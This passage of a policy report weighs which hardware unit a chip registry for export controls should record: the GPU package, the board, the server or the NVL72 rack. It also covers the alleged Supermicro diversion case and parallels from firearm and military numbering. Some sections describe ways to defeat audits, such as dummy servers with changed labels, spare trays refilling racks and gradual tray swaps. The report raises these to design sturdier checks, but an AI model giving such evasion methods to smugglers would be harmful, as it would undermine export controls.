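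Workshops have also doubled the memory of an older card, the RTX 2080 Ti, by replacing the memory chips on the original board. The board number still matches the GPU, and the GPU's rated computing power (TPP) is unchanged because TPP doesn't count memory. A registry could ignore the change unless it also recorded memory capacity.

The RTX 4090 is imperfect evidence about data-centre GPUs. An H100 has its memory inside the package, so moving it to a new board would not add any. The package is also larger and more expensive, so a workshop risks more by heating it. The usual reason to move one would be to rescue a good GPU from a damaged board or to give a smuggled GPU a new number. There is much less public evidence that workshops do this with H100s. But the tools and skills are similar, and an H100 sells for many times the price of a gaming card, so it would be unwise to base a registry on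 the assumption that nobody will try to move one.

A regulator could at least use these conversions to test cheaply whether a GPU's UUID stays with the package. A result from an RTX 4090 would strictly apply only to that model, but if its UUID changed, the regulator would have a strong reason to test the data-centre GPUs before relying on their UUIDs.

### Why the trade uses server serial numbers

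The server maker installs the boards, tests the finished machine and puts one serial number on the chassis. The packing list, the support contract and the buyer's asset register then normally use that number. This is sensible because people handle the server as one machine at each of these steps.

Export paperwork works the same way. An exporter classifies the product and states the number of units in the shipment and their value. US exporters generally do not have to give a server's serial number in their electronic filing, although they do have to give the identification number of a used car. The serial numbers are in the seller's commercial documents. If a US official later makes a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are still where the buyer promised, the official can compare the hardware with the serial numbers in those documents.

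For an auditor, the server is the easiest unit to count. Its label is often visible without opening anything, and one label may cover eight GPUs. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs in such servers has 12,500 server labels. To read the board labels, the auditor would have to shut down each server, open it and perhaps remove the coolers.

The count is a poor measure of how many GPUs are present, however, because an owner can take them out and keep the server. Suppose a company buys 100 servers with eight H100s each, and later sells the GPU baseboards from 30 of them. The company now has 240 fewer GPUs, but a registry of servers would show no change, because all 100 chassis are still at the declared address with their original labels. The 30 empty servers still have their CPUs and disks, so they can start up and report their serial numbers over the network.

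This kind of removal makes economic sense because GPUs account for most of the price of an AI server, so an owner who sells the baseboard without the chassis gives up little. Many server makers build around the HGX design, so the buyer can look for a compatible chassis without going back to the company that made the original.

Ordinary work on a server causes milder versions of the same error. An operator might move two GPU cards from one machine to another, or replace older cards with faster ones. The server entry stays open, but its performance figure is now wrong. The regulator could require an update after every change, but it would then have to keep track of boards anyway.

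A server stores its electronic serial number in memory on the motherboard. Makers commonly instruct technicians who replace a motherboard to write the old number into the new one, which keeps the support contract in order. The number therefore has to be rewritable, so a matching number doesn't prove that the server is the original machine.

### Results on the seven tests

| Test | Board with a soldered GPU | Server |
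|---|---|---|
| Unique | Yes, with the maker's name; some gaming boards report no number | Yes, with the maker's name |
| Hard to move to another object | Fails: labels come off, and a workshop can move the GPU | Fails: labels come off, and a technician can move the GPUs |
| Unchanged by ordinary repair | Mostly, until somebody replaces the board | The number stays, but the list of GPUs may become wrong |
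| Readable by an inspector | Only with the server open, or before installation | Yes, usually from outside |
| Readable remotely | Usually, but as an unsigned number | Yes, but as an unsigned number that a technician can rewrite |
| Cheap at the number of entries implied | 50,000 to 100,000 for 100,000 GPUs on Superchips or modules | 12,500 to 25,000 for the same GPUs |
| Proportional to computing power | Fails without a GPU count for each model | Fails without a GPU count for each machine |

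The board is clearly better for tracing, because moving a GPU to another board requires a workshop and risks damaging the GPU, while a technician can empty a server in an afternoon. The server is better for tracking holdings and establishing who is answerable.

The board and the server both fail the proportionality test, but the board's failure is easier to correct. A Superchip ships with two GPUs and normally keeps two, so one published table could give the GPU count for every board of that model. A server of a given model may ship with four GPUs or eight, and its owner can change the number later.

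The labels are a more serious problem. Prosecutors in New York have described what can happen when an inspection depends on them.

### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China. The fullest official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which stresses that all the facts it takes from the indictment are allegations. The department refers only to a "U.S. Manufacturer", but Supermicro (2026) has confirmed that two of the men were its employees and the third was a contractor. The three are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

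Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and often shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan. After delivery, Company-1 allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million worth went to China.

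The department gives no total for the servers or the GPUs inside them. Prosecutors don't need an exact total to prove a conspiracy, but an official estimating how much compute China gained would. If an eight-GPU server cost between $300,000 and $500,000, a plausible range for these models, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 5,000 to 8,300 servers with 40,000 to 67,000 GPUs, and $510 million would buy 1,000 to 1,700 servers. An FBI official quoted in the release spoke of "hundreds of servers", which looks low beside those figures. A second version of the announcement, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, has "significant quantities" in the same official's statement instead. Any estimate of computing power also depends on the GPU models, because the servers contained a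 mix of H100, H200 and B200 GPUs.

The group allegedly got past several checks. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* reports, citing the indictment, that Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as the orders grew. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

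| Check | What it relied on | How the group allegedly deceived the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's approval of the orders | Documents naming Company-1 as the end user | False records and messages |
| Review of Company-1's capacity | Data-centre leases | False leases |
| Supermicro's audit, August 2025 | Servers in a rented warehouse | Dummy servers |
| Commerce Department inspection, December 2025 | Servers, boxes and serial-number labels | Dummy servers with changed labels |

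According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the group staged thousands of "non-working, physical replicas" of Supermicro's servers after the real ones had left for China. Before the Commerce Department's visit, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker unpacking some of the replicas from the August audit, changing the labels and serial-number stickers on the machines and their boxes, and repacking them in Supermicro packaging.

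A registry of servers would have done little to prevent this. The inspector would have compared a list of serial numbers with the labels and perhaps counted the boxes. If the labels matched the list, every entry would have passed. The inspector could have checked the wrong machines even if Supermicro's sales records were completely accurate.

Adding board serial numbers would have made the deception more work. An inspector could have opened a few servers and looked for eight boards with the right labels, so the group would also have needed convincing copies of the boards or the empty shells of real ones. It had allegedly already prepared thousands of replica servers, so this extra work might not have stopped it. The inspector needed a sign that the servers contained working chips.

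### Where the case stands

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun later pleaded guilty, on 8 October, to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he pleaded under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027. His plea makes the central story more credible, but it doesn't prove the case against the other two.

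Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Chang had not appeared in court by October.

Supermicro is not a defendant. Its independent directors completed an investigation in August 2026 and found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme. Supermicro adopted all the directors' recommendations for its export compliance programme, but its announcement doesn't specify any change in how auditors will check hardware. *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) reports that agencies including the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Securities and Exchange Commission have since sent the company subpoenas or inquiries.

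An earlier review shows how little an auditor may learn from documents. In 2024 a Supermicro board member examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls or knew of any diversion. Gerut notes that the alleged scheme was under way at the time, according to the dates in Liaw's court records. The 11 transactions may have been unrelated to it, but a reviewer who picked one of Company-1's orders would have seen paperwork that, if prosecutors are right, the group had prepared for reviewers to find.

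### What an electronic check would have changed

The dummy servers did not work, so an inspector could have exposed them by plugging in a few, without any cryptography. The inspector would have needed to choose the machines on the spot, because a host who chose them could have kept a few real servers ready for the test.

A group that expected a power test would probably prepare for it. It could buy cheap working servers, fit them into the right chassis and change the software to display the expected serial numbers and GPU names. Attestation is useful against this second kind of dummy because a server without an H100 can't produce an H100's signature, whatever its software displays.

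The inspector would also need each GPU's certificate on file, because Company-1 could have borrowed a few genuine GPUs from another data centre. Server makers already start up and test their machines before shipping, so Supermicro could have collected the certificates then at modest cost and filed them under the server's serial number.

All three GPU models in the indictment support attestation, although Fleet Intelligence's daily check would cover only the B200s.

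In this case the real GPUs were allegedly in China and perhaps still worked. Someone could have tried to forward the inspector's nonce to one of them and return its signature through the dummy. The inspector can make that much harder by first disconnecting the server from the network and then attaching only a trusted laptop.

Testing hardware in a warehouse is awkward. An eight-GPU H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts at full load, and a storage room may not have a suitable supply. Liquid-cooled machines also need coolant. The inspector could bring a portable test bench and test one module at a time, or have the holder install a random selection in a data centre under supervision. A regulator could also write the rule so that hardware doesn't count as verified while it is in a box. The holder would then have a reason to install it, and a company that left thousands of expensive servers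 in storage for months would have to explain why.

Timing is a more basic limit. At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China by mid-May 2025, so even a perfect check during Supermicro's August audit would have found the fraud about three months after those servers had gone. If each GPU had been required to send its first signed answer within 30 days of delivery, Supermicro or the Commerce Department could have started to notice missing answers from the spring shipments by early summer and stopped further deliveries. The rule would not have brought the first servers back, but it might have prevented much of the later diversion if it had applied from 2024.

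The results would also have to go to somebody outside the scheme. Supermicro's compliance staff allegedly became suspicious and placed holds, which two senior people worked to remove. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* cites the prosecutors' claim that one company auditor was off enjoying himself at the front company's expense when he should have been inspecting the site. A signed answer sent straight to the regulator doesn't depend on that auditor. If the answers had gone to Supermicro's sales side instead, the two senior people might have explained away the failures.

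Some checks have to happen before there is any hardware to examine. In another case, involving an October 2023 server order, the U.S. Department of Justice says the maker of the chips for 600 of the servers tried and failed to verify their end user in Thailand. An identity check could not have helped at that point, because it identifies the GPU that is present and can't show whether a future buyer is honest. The seller had to judge from emails and company records, and it noticed that nobody from the Thai company was copied on a message about the compliance review.

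US rules now require more at this earlier stage. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced computing hardware to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer it within those countries, as Morrison Foerster explains. Buyers with headquarters in the United States can qualify for an exclusion, but the exporter or transferor then has to file a report. A company such as Company-1 would therefore probably face a licence application before delivery if it was in one of the four listed Southeast Asian countries. The Commerce Department could use the applications and reports to record which GPUs the maker installed in each server, listed by the server's serial number.

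## Registering the rack-scale system

For an NVL72, one entry per rack looks like the natural choice, rather than 72 entries for its GPUs. The maker sells the compute trays inside a rack, and the operator plans power, cooling and jobs for the whole rack. The trays are also servers, so a registry could treat them that way instead.

### The case for the rack

Lenovo sells its own version of the GB300 NVL72. It assembles the rack at the factory, then tests and supports it as one product. Customers have to quote the rack's serial number to get support, so the operator has a reason to keep that number on file, whatever the law requires.

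A running rack is hard to hide. Lenovo's version draws 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155, and about 90% of its heat leaves through liquid, so it needs a heavy electrical supply and a liquid-cooling system. An inspector can check the declared number of racks against the site's electricity meter. At full load, 100 racks would draw about 13.5 megawatts. If the meter never showed more than 7 megawatts, the operator would have to explain whether half the racks were idle or half the GPUs were missing.

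A rack is also hard to move. The empty frame weighs 185 kilograms, each of the 18 compute trays weighs 29, and each of the nine switch trays weighs 17. Together they weigh 860 kilograms, not counting power shelves, cables and pipes. But this weight gives less protection than it seems to, because all 72 GPUs are in the compute trays, and a single tray weighs about as much as an overpacked large suitcase.

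### How an NVL72 goes together

The frame has a metal bar down the back that carries power, two manifolds that carry coolant, and four cable cartridges. Each cartridge is a protective housing for the copper wires that connect the compute trays to the switch trays. Power shelves turn the building's supply into direct current at about 50 volts and feed it to the bar.

Each tray slides in on rails until its rear connectors meet the bar, the manifolds and the cartridges. Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack* describes how a technician fits a replacement. The tray arrives in its own carton, with nitrogen sealed in its cooling loop and a tag showing the pressure, so a drop reveals a leak. The technician releases the nitrogen, pumps in coolant until the bubbles stop, screws rails to the sides, takes the covers off the connectors, slides the tray in and closes the handles. The job requires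 training, a pump and lifting gear.

Any two GPUs in the rack can exchange data through a single switch chip. According to NVIDIA (2025), each switch chip has 72 NVLink ports. The rack's 18 switch chips therefore have 1,296 ports, or 18 for each GPU, and each GPU has one link to every switch chip.

Software then turns the wired GPUs into a pool. NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide* (2025) describes three programs that do this work:

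1. The subnet manager, which runs on a switch tray, finds the connected GPUs and switches, gives their ports addresses and tells the switches where to forward data.
2. Fabric Manager, also on a switch tray, works with the GPU driver to start up the GPUs and set the routes, which joins their memory into one fabric.
3. IMEX, which runs on every compute tray, lets a program on one tray use the memory of a GPU on another. The trays exchange the details over an ordinary network, then read and write the memory over NVLink.

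A program can then use GPUs in 18 separate computers much as if they shared one memory. By default, all 72 GPUs form one partition, a group whose members can communicate over NVLink. But NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* explains that an administrator can create several partitions instead, so one machine can become three without any change to the hardware.

### Three numbers that could identify a rack

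A registry could take a rack's number from the maker's paperwork, the rack's electronics or the software that runs the NVLink fabric.

The paperwork contains both order codes and serial numbers. An order code can't identify an individual unit because it describes a model, and it doesn't always do that reliably. Lenovo's list of models gives the compute tray and the switch tray different codes, but its parts list for the complete rack shows the switch tray's code for both, so a clerk counting by code would find 27 identical trays. The rack's serial number is a better identifier because each rack has its own, but it identifies the steel frame, which does no computing.

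The electronic number is the chassis serial number, which each GPU reports along with its own identifiers. According to NVIDIA's *NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation*, a manual for the software that manages the fabric, the software reads this number from one of the cable cartridges. The number has 13 characters, as does the cartridge's own serial number in a sample printout from NVIDIA, so the two may be the same. It may also be a rack number that the factory stored on the cartridge. In either case, the number is held on a removable part, since Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* lists the cartridge among the parts that a trained technician can replace, together with the power bar, the manifolds, the rails and both kinds of tray.

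The fabric's identifier is the domain UUID, which names a set of GPUs connected by NVLink. Unlike with a GPU's UUID, the operator has to supply it, and Fabric Manager waits indefinitely until that happens. A registry that relied on the domain UUID would let each operator choose the identifiers for its own racks.

None of the three comes with a signature, because a rack's frame has no processor or key to produce one. An inspector can only query the parts inside the rack.

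### What the numbers do in ordinary use

| Event | Serial number on the frame | Chassis serial number | Domain UUID | Change in the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technician replaces a compute tray | Same | Same | Same | Four leave and four arrive |
| A technician replaces a switch tray | Same | Same | Same, if the operator keeps the setting | None |
| A technician replaces a cable cartridge | Same | May change | Same | None |
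| The operator moves all 18 compute trays to another frame | Different | Different | Whatever the operator enters | None |
| The operator links two 36-GPU racks | Two numbers | Two numbers | One | None |
| Eight GPUs stop working | Same | Same | Same | None, unless somebody has removed them |

All three numbers stay the same when four GPUs are removed, and some change even when no GPU is removed, which is nearly the reverse of what a registry needs.

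Replacing a switch tray could cause a small registration problem. The fabric's controller runs on one of the trays, typically the first in the rack, according to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*. If that tray fails, the operator presumably has to re-enter the domain UUID on the replacement or restore it from a backup. Somebody in a hurry might generate a new UUID instead, and the registry would seem to have lost one rack and gained another.

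A registry of racks needs a rule for when an entry begins if the rack travels in parts. According to Lenovo's parts list, NVIDIA supplies the cable cartridges, and some customers' racks come without them. Such a rack leaves the factory without the part that holds its electronic number. If the compute trays also travel separately, the registry has no entry for their 72 GPUs until somebody finishes assembling the rack, so a smuggler could avoid registration by never finishing it.

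NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the company's March conference that installation used to take two days but takes two hours with the new Vera Rubin system (*Transcript*, 2026). Taking the system apart is presumably quicker too, which weakens the argument that a rack is hard to move.

Spare trays would not get a registry entry. Lenovo recommends keeping at least 2% extra on site and sells them individually packaged. An operator with 1,389 racks has about 25,000 compute trays in use and would need 500 spares. Those spares contain 2,000 GPUs, enough to fill nearly 28 racks. A dishonest operator could easily use them to refill gaps in its racks before an inspection.

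When two half-size racks are linked, even the number of racks can depend on a setting. For this layout, the controller needs a topology setting for "72 GPUs, two chassis" and uses a file that matches each chassis to its serial number. NVIDIA explains that the operator can load that file from another computer. The controller also has a setting for a single chassis with 36 GPUs, so if the operator unplugged the cables between the racks and changed the setting, each rack could presumably run alone. A registry that defined a rack by its links would then need two entries instead of one, although nobody had bought or sold anything.

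GPUs that are out of service are harder to judge, because an honest operator's rack often has some. NVIDIA gives settings for partitions of 72, 68 and 64 GPUs, which correspond to 18, 17 and 16 full trays, so an operator might well run jobs on 64 GPUs and keep two trays in reserve. The rack's entry would be the same whether those trays were idle, broken or sold. To tell the difference, an auditor needs the controller query that lists each GPU's identifier and state of health. Another query returns the maximum number of GPUs expected in the domain, which would presumably still be 72 after a tray had been removed.

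### How many original trays make the same rack

A regulator could try to tie the rack's identity to its contents, so that the entry stays valid as long as the rack keeps some fixed share of its original compute trays. This raises the ship of Theseus problem, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced its planks one by one. The problem is harder for a registry because some rack owners will try to cheat.

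Suppose the regulator lets a rack keep its entry if it holds at least half of its original trays, or nine out of 18. An operator with 100 racks could sell nine trays from each, 3,600 GPUs in total, without closing any entries. If the operator instead moved nine of a rack's trays into a second frame, both racks would hold half of the originals and both could claim the old entry. Requiring more than half prevents the double claim. But then if an operator spread a rack's trays evenly over three frames, none of the three would qualify, even though all 72 GPUs were still in the building.

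Requiring a rack to keep a larger share of its original trays catches more thefts but also flags more repairs. Suppose a rack must keep 17 of its 18 trays, and operators ordinarily replace 10% of trays a year (an invented figure, since they rarely publish theirs). If faults strike at random, a rack has about a 55% chance of losing two or more trays in a year. In a fleet of 1,389 racks, some 760 would lose their identity through routine maintenance, and officials would have to look for the few real thefts among them.

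The regulator would also have to decide what "original" means. If it compares each rack with its previous filing, an operator can replace six trays before every filing. After three filings the rack has no original trays left, yet it has passed a half-share test each time. If the regulator compares the rack with its first filing, honest repairs add up. With 15% of trays replaced each year, the average rack would have about nine original trays after four years and eight after five. Many racks would therefore fail the test at roughly the age when their owners most needed to repair them.

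Counting GPUs instead of trays changes little, because each tray carries four. The regulator could drop the threshold and require a report of every swap. This would work because the registry would then be tracking trays, and the rack's entry would add only their location.

### Linked systems that fill several racks

The NVL72 suits a registry of racks unusually well because, unlike in other large systems, the hardware that works as one machine fits in one rack.

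| System | AI processors joined by the fast links | Racks | AI processors in one rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NVL72 | 72 | 1 | 72 |
| NVIDIA NVL36x2 | 72 | 2 | 36 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 16 | 32 in twelve racks, none in four |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 144, not counting separate switches | 64 |
| NVIDIA Kyber rack (planned) | 144 | 1 | 144 |
| NVIDIA optical system (planned) | 576 | Presumably 8 | 72 |

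Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses optical links to connect processors in twelve racks through switches in four more. A registry would need 16 entries to list the system by rack, including four for racks with no AI processors. It could instead list the whole system in one entry, but it would then have to decide whether the system was still the same after a customer removed a rack of 32 processors.

The linked system is an even less stable unit in Google's TPU pods. Google puts 64 Ironwood TPUs in a rack and connects the racks through optical switches, which can join different racks for different jobs. Google can also route around a faulty rack or divide a pod among several customers. An entry for "the TPUs that are linked together" could change whenever a large job ended. An entry for the full pod would be more stable, but removing a whole rack would change its contents by only 0.7%.

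Huang presented NVIDIA's Kyber rack, which will hold 144 GPUs in a single NVLink domain. Its compute nodes slide in vertically and plug into a midplane, a board across the middle of the rack that replaces the cable system. NVIDIA will presumably have to store the chassis serial number somewhere other than a cable cartridge, so a registry that had adopted that number would need to check again which part stores it. Huang also described using optical links to extend the existing rack design to 576 GPUs. A registry that defined the unit by NVLink would then list systems of 36, 72, 144 and 576 GPUs as the same kind of unit.

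### The rack as an address

A reasonable defense of registering racks is that the registry doesn't need a rack to remain the same object. A rack could serve as an address for GPUs, much as a street address stays useful when one family moves out and another moves in. Operators already use racks this way. NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* shows that an administrator adding a rack by hand to the company's cluster-management software enters a rack number and a pair of coordinates.

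The hardware can supply much of the address. A sample record from NVIDIA lists a GPU's domain UUID, chassis serial number, slot and tray index. The controller counts slots from 1 and trays from 0, so beyond the switch trays the slot number should be ten higher than the tray index, not nine higher as it would be if both counts started at the same number.

The operator also has a practical reason to keep the grouping correct. NVIDIA's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers* explains that the scheduling software, which assigns jobs to GPUs, uses two identifiers of a GPU's position in the fabric. By default, the software places each job within one partition so that the job's GPUs can use the fast links. If the grouping were wrong, the operator's own jobs would slow down or fail. This makes careless errors less likely, but it doesn't stop an operator from editing the copy that goes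 to the regulator.

NVIDIA's controller lets an administrator define a partition by its GPUs' unique identifiers (the default) or by their locations. A GPU should belong to a partition defined by location because of the slot it sits in, whereas somebody has to add a replacement GPU to one defined by identifier. A registry could make the same distinction by recording both an identifier that stays with the GPU for life and a rack and slot that the operator updates.

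To make someone answerable for the list, a company can have the person in charge of each row confirm every month that each rack holds what the list shows. The regulator would need other kinds of address, such as a storeroom, a repair workshop or a shipment, for hardware outside a rack. Otherwise the 500 spare trays would be missing from the list again.

With such a list, an inspector could pick a rack from the floor plan on arrival and request a signed response from every GPU in it. If only 68 of the 72 expected certificates came back, the operator would have to find the missing tray on the spares shelf or show where it had gone. An honest operator should be able to do this in a few minutes, because NVIDIA issues a return number for any system or component that a customer sends back for repair.

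## Naming one registered part and listing the others

An operator who records a permanent identifier for each GPU, and treats its rack and slot as an address, already uses one level of hardware for identification and another for location. A registry can extend this to every level. The law names one part, the **registered part**, and attaches the holder's legal duties to its entry. The other parts get **component records**, each of which identifies a part and what it is installed in. A company would have to report the sale or loss of a registered part, but not the installation of a new power shelf.

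The registered part's number would work like a car's chassis number, and nobody would need to decide how many of its original trays a rack must keep to count as the same rack. But the regulator has to choose the right part and define it in words that still fit when designs change, and American firearms law has had trouble with both.

### The part that is legally the gun

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires licensed makers and importers to put a serial number on each gun's frame or receiver, the structural part to which the firing components attach. The Act also treats a bare frame or receiver as a firearm, so a company that makes or sells only that part needs a licence. If an owner replaces the barrel, stock and sights, it is still legally the same gun.

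Congress didn't define "frame" or "receiver", so regulators defined them as a single part that houses the hammer, the bolt or breechblock, and the firing mechanism, and that is usually threaded at the front for the barrel. That definition suited the revolvers and break-open shotguns that were far more common among civilians at the time.

The AR-15, one of the most popular rifles in the United States, has a receiver made of two halves, neither of which matches the definition of a receiver. The lower half houses the hammer and trigger, and the upper half houses the bolt and holds the barrel. In 1972 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) told a California gun seller by letter that the lower half counted as the receiver. According to Small Arms Review, a firearms magazine, the letter cited no legal authority, and there is no evidence that ATF published it.

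Makers went on numbering lower halves for decades. Then criminal defendants began to point out that the part they were accused of having was not a receiver under the government's definition. Federal judges in California in 2016 and Ohio in 2019 agreed and dismissed charges. ATF warned in *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2022) that if other courts did the same, as many as 90% of US firearms might have no part subject to regulation.

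ATF first proposed to treat any part that houses at least one of the firing components as a receiver, so one gun could have had several. After more than 290,000 public comments, it settled on a single part for each gun and named that part for many common designs, with pictures. The examples come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition of Frame or Receiver* (2024) and ATF's *Does the final rule reclassify AR-15 uppers* (2022).

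| Design | Part that is legally the receiver |
|---|---|
| AR-15 | The lower part, which houses the trigger mechanism and hammer |
| AK | The part that houses the bolt |
| Steyr AUG | The central part, which houses the bolt |
| Thompson, FN FAL | The upper part, which houses the bolt |

The list identifies the upper part of an FN FAL as the numbered one, so readers don't have to guess from the AR-15, where it is the lower part. ATF also let makers keep numbering the same part on existing designs it had already classified, so AR-15 makers didn't have to start numbering the upper half. ATF estimated that the whole rule would cost $14.3 million a year.

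The rule has run into more trouble over when an unfinished piece of metal or plastic becomes a receiver. In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld ATF's authority to issue the rule by 7–2. But in August 2026, federal judge Reed O'Connor in Texas found its provisions on kits and unfinished parts unconstitutional, partly because they were too vague. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) explains that ATF weighs eight factors, including time, expertise and equipment, to decide whether someone can "readily" finish a part. The order protects only one manufacturer and the members of one gun-rights group, and only for some products, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). In May 2026, ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* indicated that the agency was still reviewing the frame-or-receiver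 rule and had not proposed any change.

A chip registry would not face Second Amendment challenges, but its rules could be vague in the same way as firearm rules. It should open an entry at an event that leaves a dated record, such as the package passing the packager's final test. A phrase like "substantially complete" would lead to disputes over half-finished parts.

The AR-15 also shows the problem with numbering a part that is easy to make. Hobbyists can finish a lower receiver with modest tools and buy the other parts, which have no serial numbers. ATF counted about 45,240 suspected privately made guns of all kinds that police recovered from potential crime scenes between 2016 and 2021. A registry that attached its legal duties to a server chassis or a rack frame would have the same problem, because many workshops could build one, whereas only a few companies can make a GPU package.

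### Numbers at several levels in military supply

The US Department of Defense numbers its equipment at several levels. Suppliers mark an item with a permanent two-dimensional barcode that encodes a unique identifier. The Department requires this for items that cost $5,000 or more, and for cheaper ones that it tracks by serial number or considers essential to a mission. If a larger item contains a part that the Department tracks by serial number, both need identifiers, whatever they cost.

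The contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) calls the larger item the "parent item". A parent can be a complete assembly or an intermediate component, so one object can be both a parent and a child. For example, an aircraft engine is a child of the aircraft and the parent of its fuel pump. In an NVL72, a Superchip board would be a child of the compute tray and the parent of two GPU packages.

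The Department does not need to choose one part to register because it owns most of what it numbers. When it moves an engine from one aircraft to another, the owner stays the same. A chip registry covers many companies that buy from each other, so it has to specify which of the nested numbers is reassigned to the buyer in a sale.

Much of the military's equipment was already in use when marking began, so the Department of Defense's *Virtual UII Guide* (2006) let officials assign an identifier first and apply the physical mark later, when it was convenient. Officials could do this as long as the item's existing markings tied it to its new number. A chip registry could likewise enter H100s that are already running, using their UUIDs and board serial numbers.

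According to MilPac's *IUID Registry*, a software vendor's help page, the Department's delivery system registers items automatically when officials accept a shipment, but contractors may have to submit the parts inside those items to the registry themselves. Some contractors will presumably forget, so a chip registry should take a tray and its GPUs in one filing to avoid registering trays without their contents.

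### A signed parts list for one computer

Computer makers can already issue a signed parts list, called a platform certificate, for an individual machine. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) requires the list to give each part's type, maker and model. The issuer can add a serial number and a network address, and can state whether a technician can replace the part on site. A listed part can have its own certificate with a list of smaller parts, so the certificates form a tree. The larger part's certificate can include a hash of the signature on the smaller part's certificate, which exposes any substitution.

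A reseller who later changes the machine can issue a delta certificate, which refers to the previous certificate and lists only the differences, each marked as added, modified or removed. A checker starts with the factory's list and applies each change in order to work out what the machine should now contain.

The trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip with its own keys, is the one part that must stay the same throughout. Replacing it rules out issuing a delta certificate and is a reason to revoke the original certificate. In this report's terms, the TPM is the registered part and the rest are component records.

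That is sensible for a buyer who wants to know whether anyone tampered with a server on its way from the factory. It would work poorly for measuring compute, because an owner could take eight GPUs out of a server, list them as removed, and still have a valid chain of certificates for the same machine. The 2020 specification also makes component serial numbers optional, classing them among "properties that are not security related".

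Version 2.1, which the Trusted Computing Group published in January 2026, accepts sources of identity other than a TPM, including DICE. A GPU with its own key could perhaps take the TPM's place. In the same month, the group specified how suppliers of business PCs and servers should provide these certificates. A regulator could therefore adopt an existing file format, and the US National Security Agency's *v2.1 Overview* documents how to use the latest version. The regulator would have to make serial numbers compulsory and set a deadline for reporting changes. If parts change and nobody issues a delta certificate, the old list remains valid even though it is wrong.

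### Naming the part before the product goes on sale

A chip made of chiplets could have no single part that meets a registry's definition, a problem that split receivers caused in gun law. Suppose a regulator in 2022 had studied NVIDIA's H100 and defined the registered part as "the die that performs the calculations and controls the memory". The H100 has one such die, but AMD's MI300X, launched the following year, has none because its compute dies perform the calculations and its input-output dies control the memory. AMD could have argued that the MI300X, its most powerful chip at the time, had no part that needed to be registered.

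A definition based on the package would have worked for the MI300X, but a future design could split the package too, with compute dies in one package and their memory in another, joined by an optical link. No general definition will cover every arrangement, so the rule should name the registered part for each product type, as ATF's rule does for each gun design.

| Product type | Registered part | What the listing settles | Number to file |
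|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | Package | Two compute dies make one entry | GPU UUID |
| AMD MI300A | Package | The CPU dies inside need no separate treatment | The physical GPU's `unique_id` |
| Google Ironwood | Package | Two devices in software make one entry | One that Google would have to supply |
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra (planned) | Everything on one substrate | Two interposers would make one entry | For NVIDIA to specify before launch |
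| Cerebras WSE-3 | The wafer-sized die | 84 printed fields make one entry | Lot and wafer number |

The list has to exist before the first sale. The AR-15 had been on the market for years when ATF wrote its 1972 letter, and by then any other answer would have left existing rifles with the serial number on the wrong part. The packager files the first report on a chip, so it needs to know what to report before production starts. DAU's *Item Unique Identification*, guidance from the US military's training university for procurement staff, likewise calls for engineers to consider what to mark while they are still designing a product.

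A designer would submit a parts diagram a few months before launch and propose the registered part and the number to file, and the registry would publish its decision. ATF offers gun makers something similar for new guns, but only if they ask. A chip registry should make the step compulsory, because there are few designers and each launches only a handful of data-centre products a year. It also needs a default for any product that launches without a decision. "The smallest sealed part that contains a compute die" would work for nearly everything now on sale.

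### Fields and consistency rules

Suppose the regulator chooses the package for ordinary GPUs. The registry then needs the fields below.

| Level | Identifier | Parent | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack, storeroom, workshop or shipment | Rack serial number, room code or consignment number | A site, or none for a shipment | Person responsible, contents |
| Tray or server | Maker and serial number | One rack or other place | Model, slot, boards inside |
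| Board | Maker and board serial number | One tray, or a place if loose | Part number, packages on it |
| Package (registered part) | Maker and permanent identifier | One board, or a place if loose | Owner, model, TPP, certificate fingerprint |
| Dies and memory stacks | ECID or stack serial number, if the packager has it | One package | Type of part |

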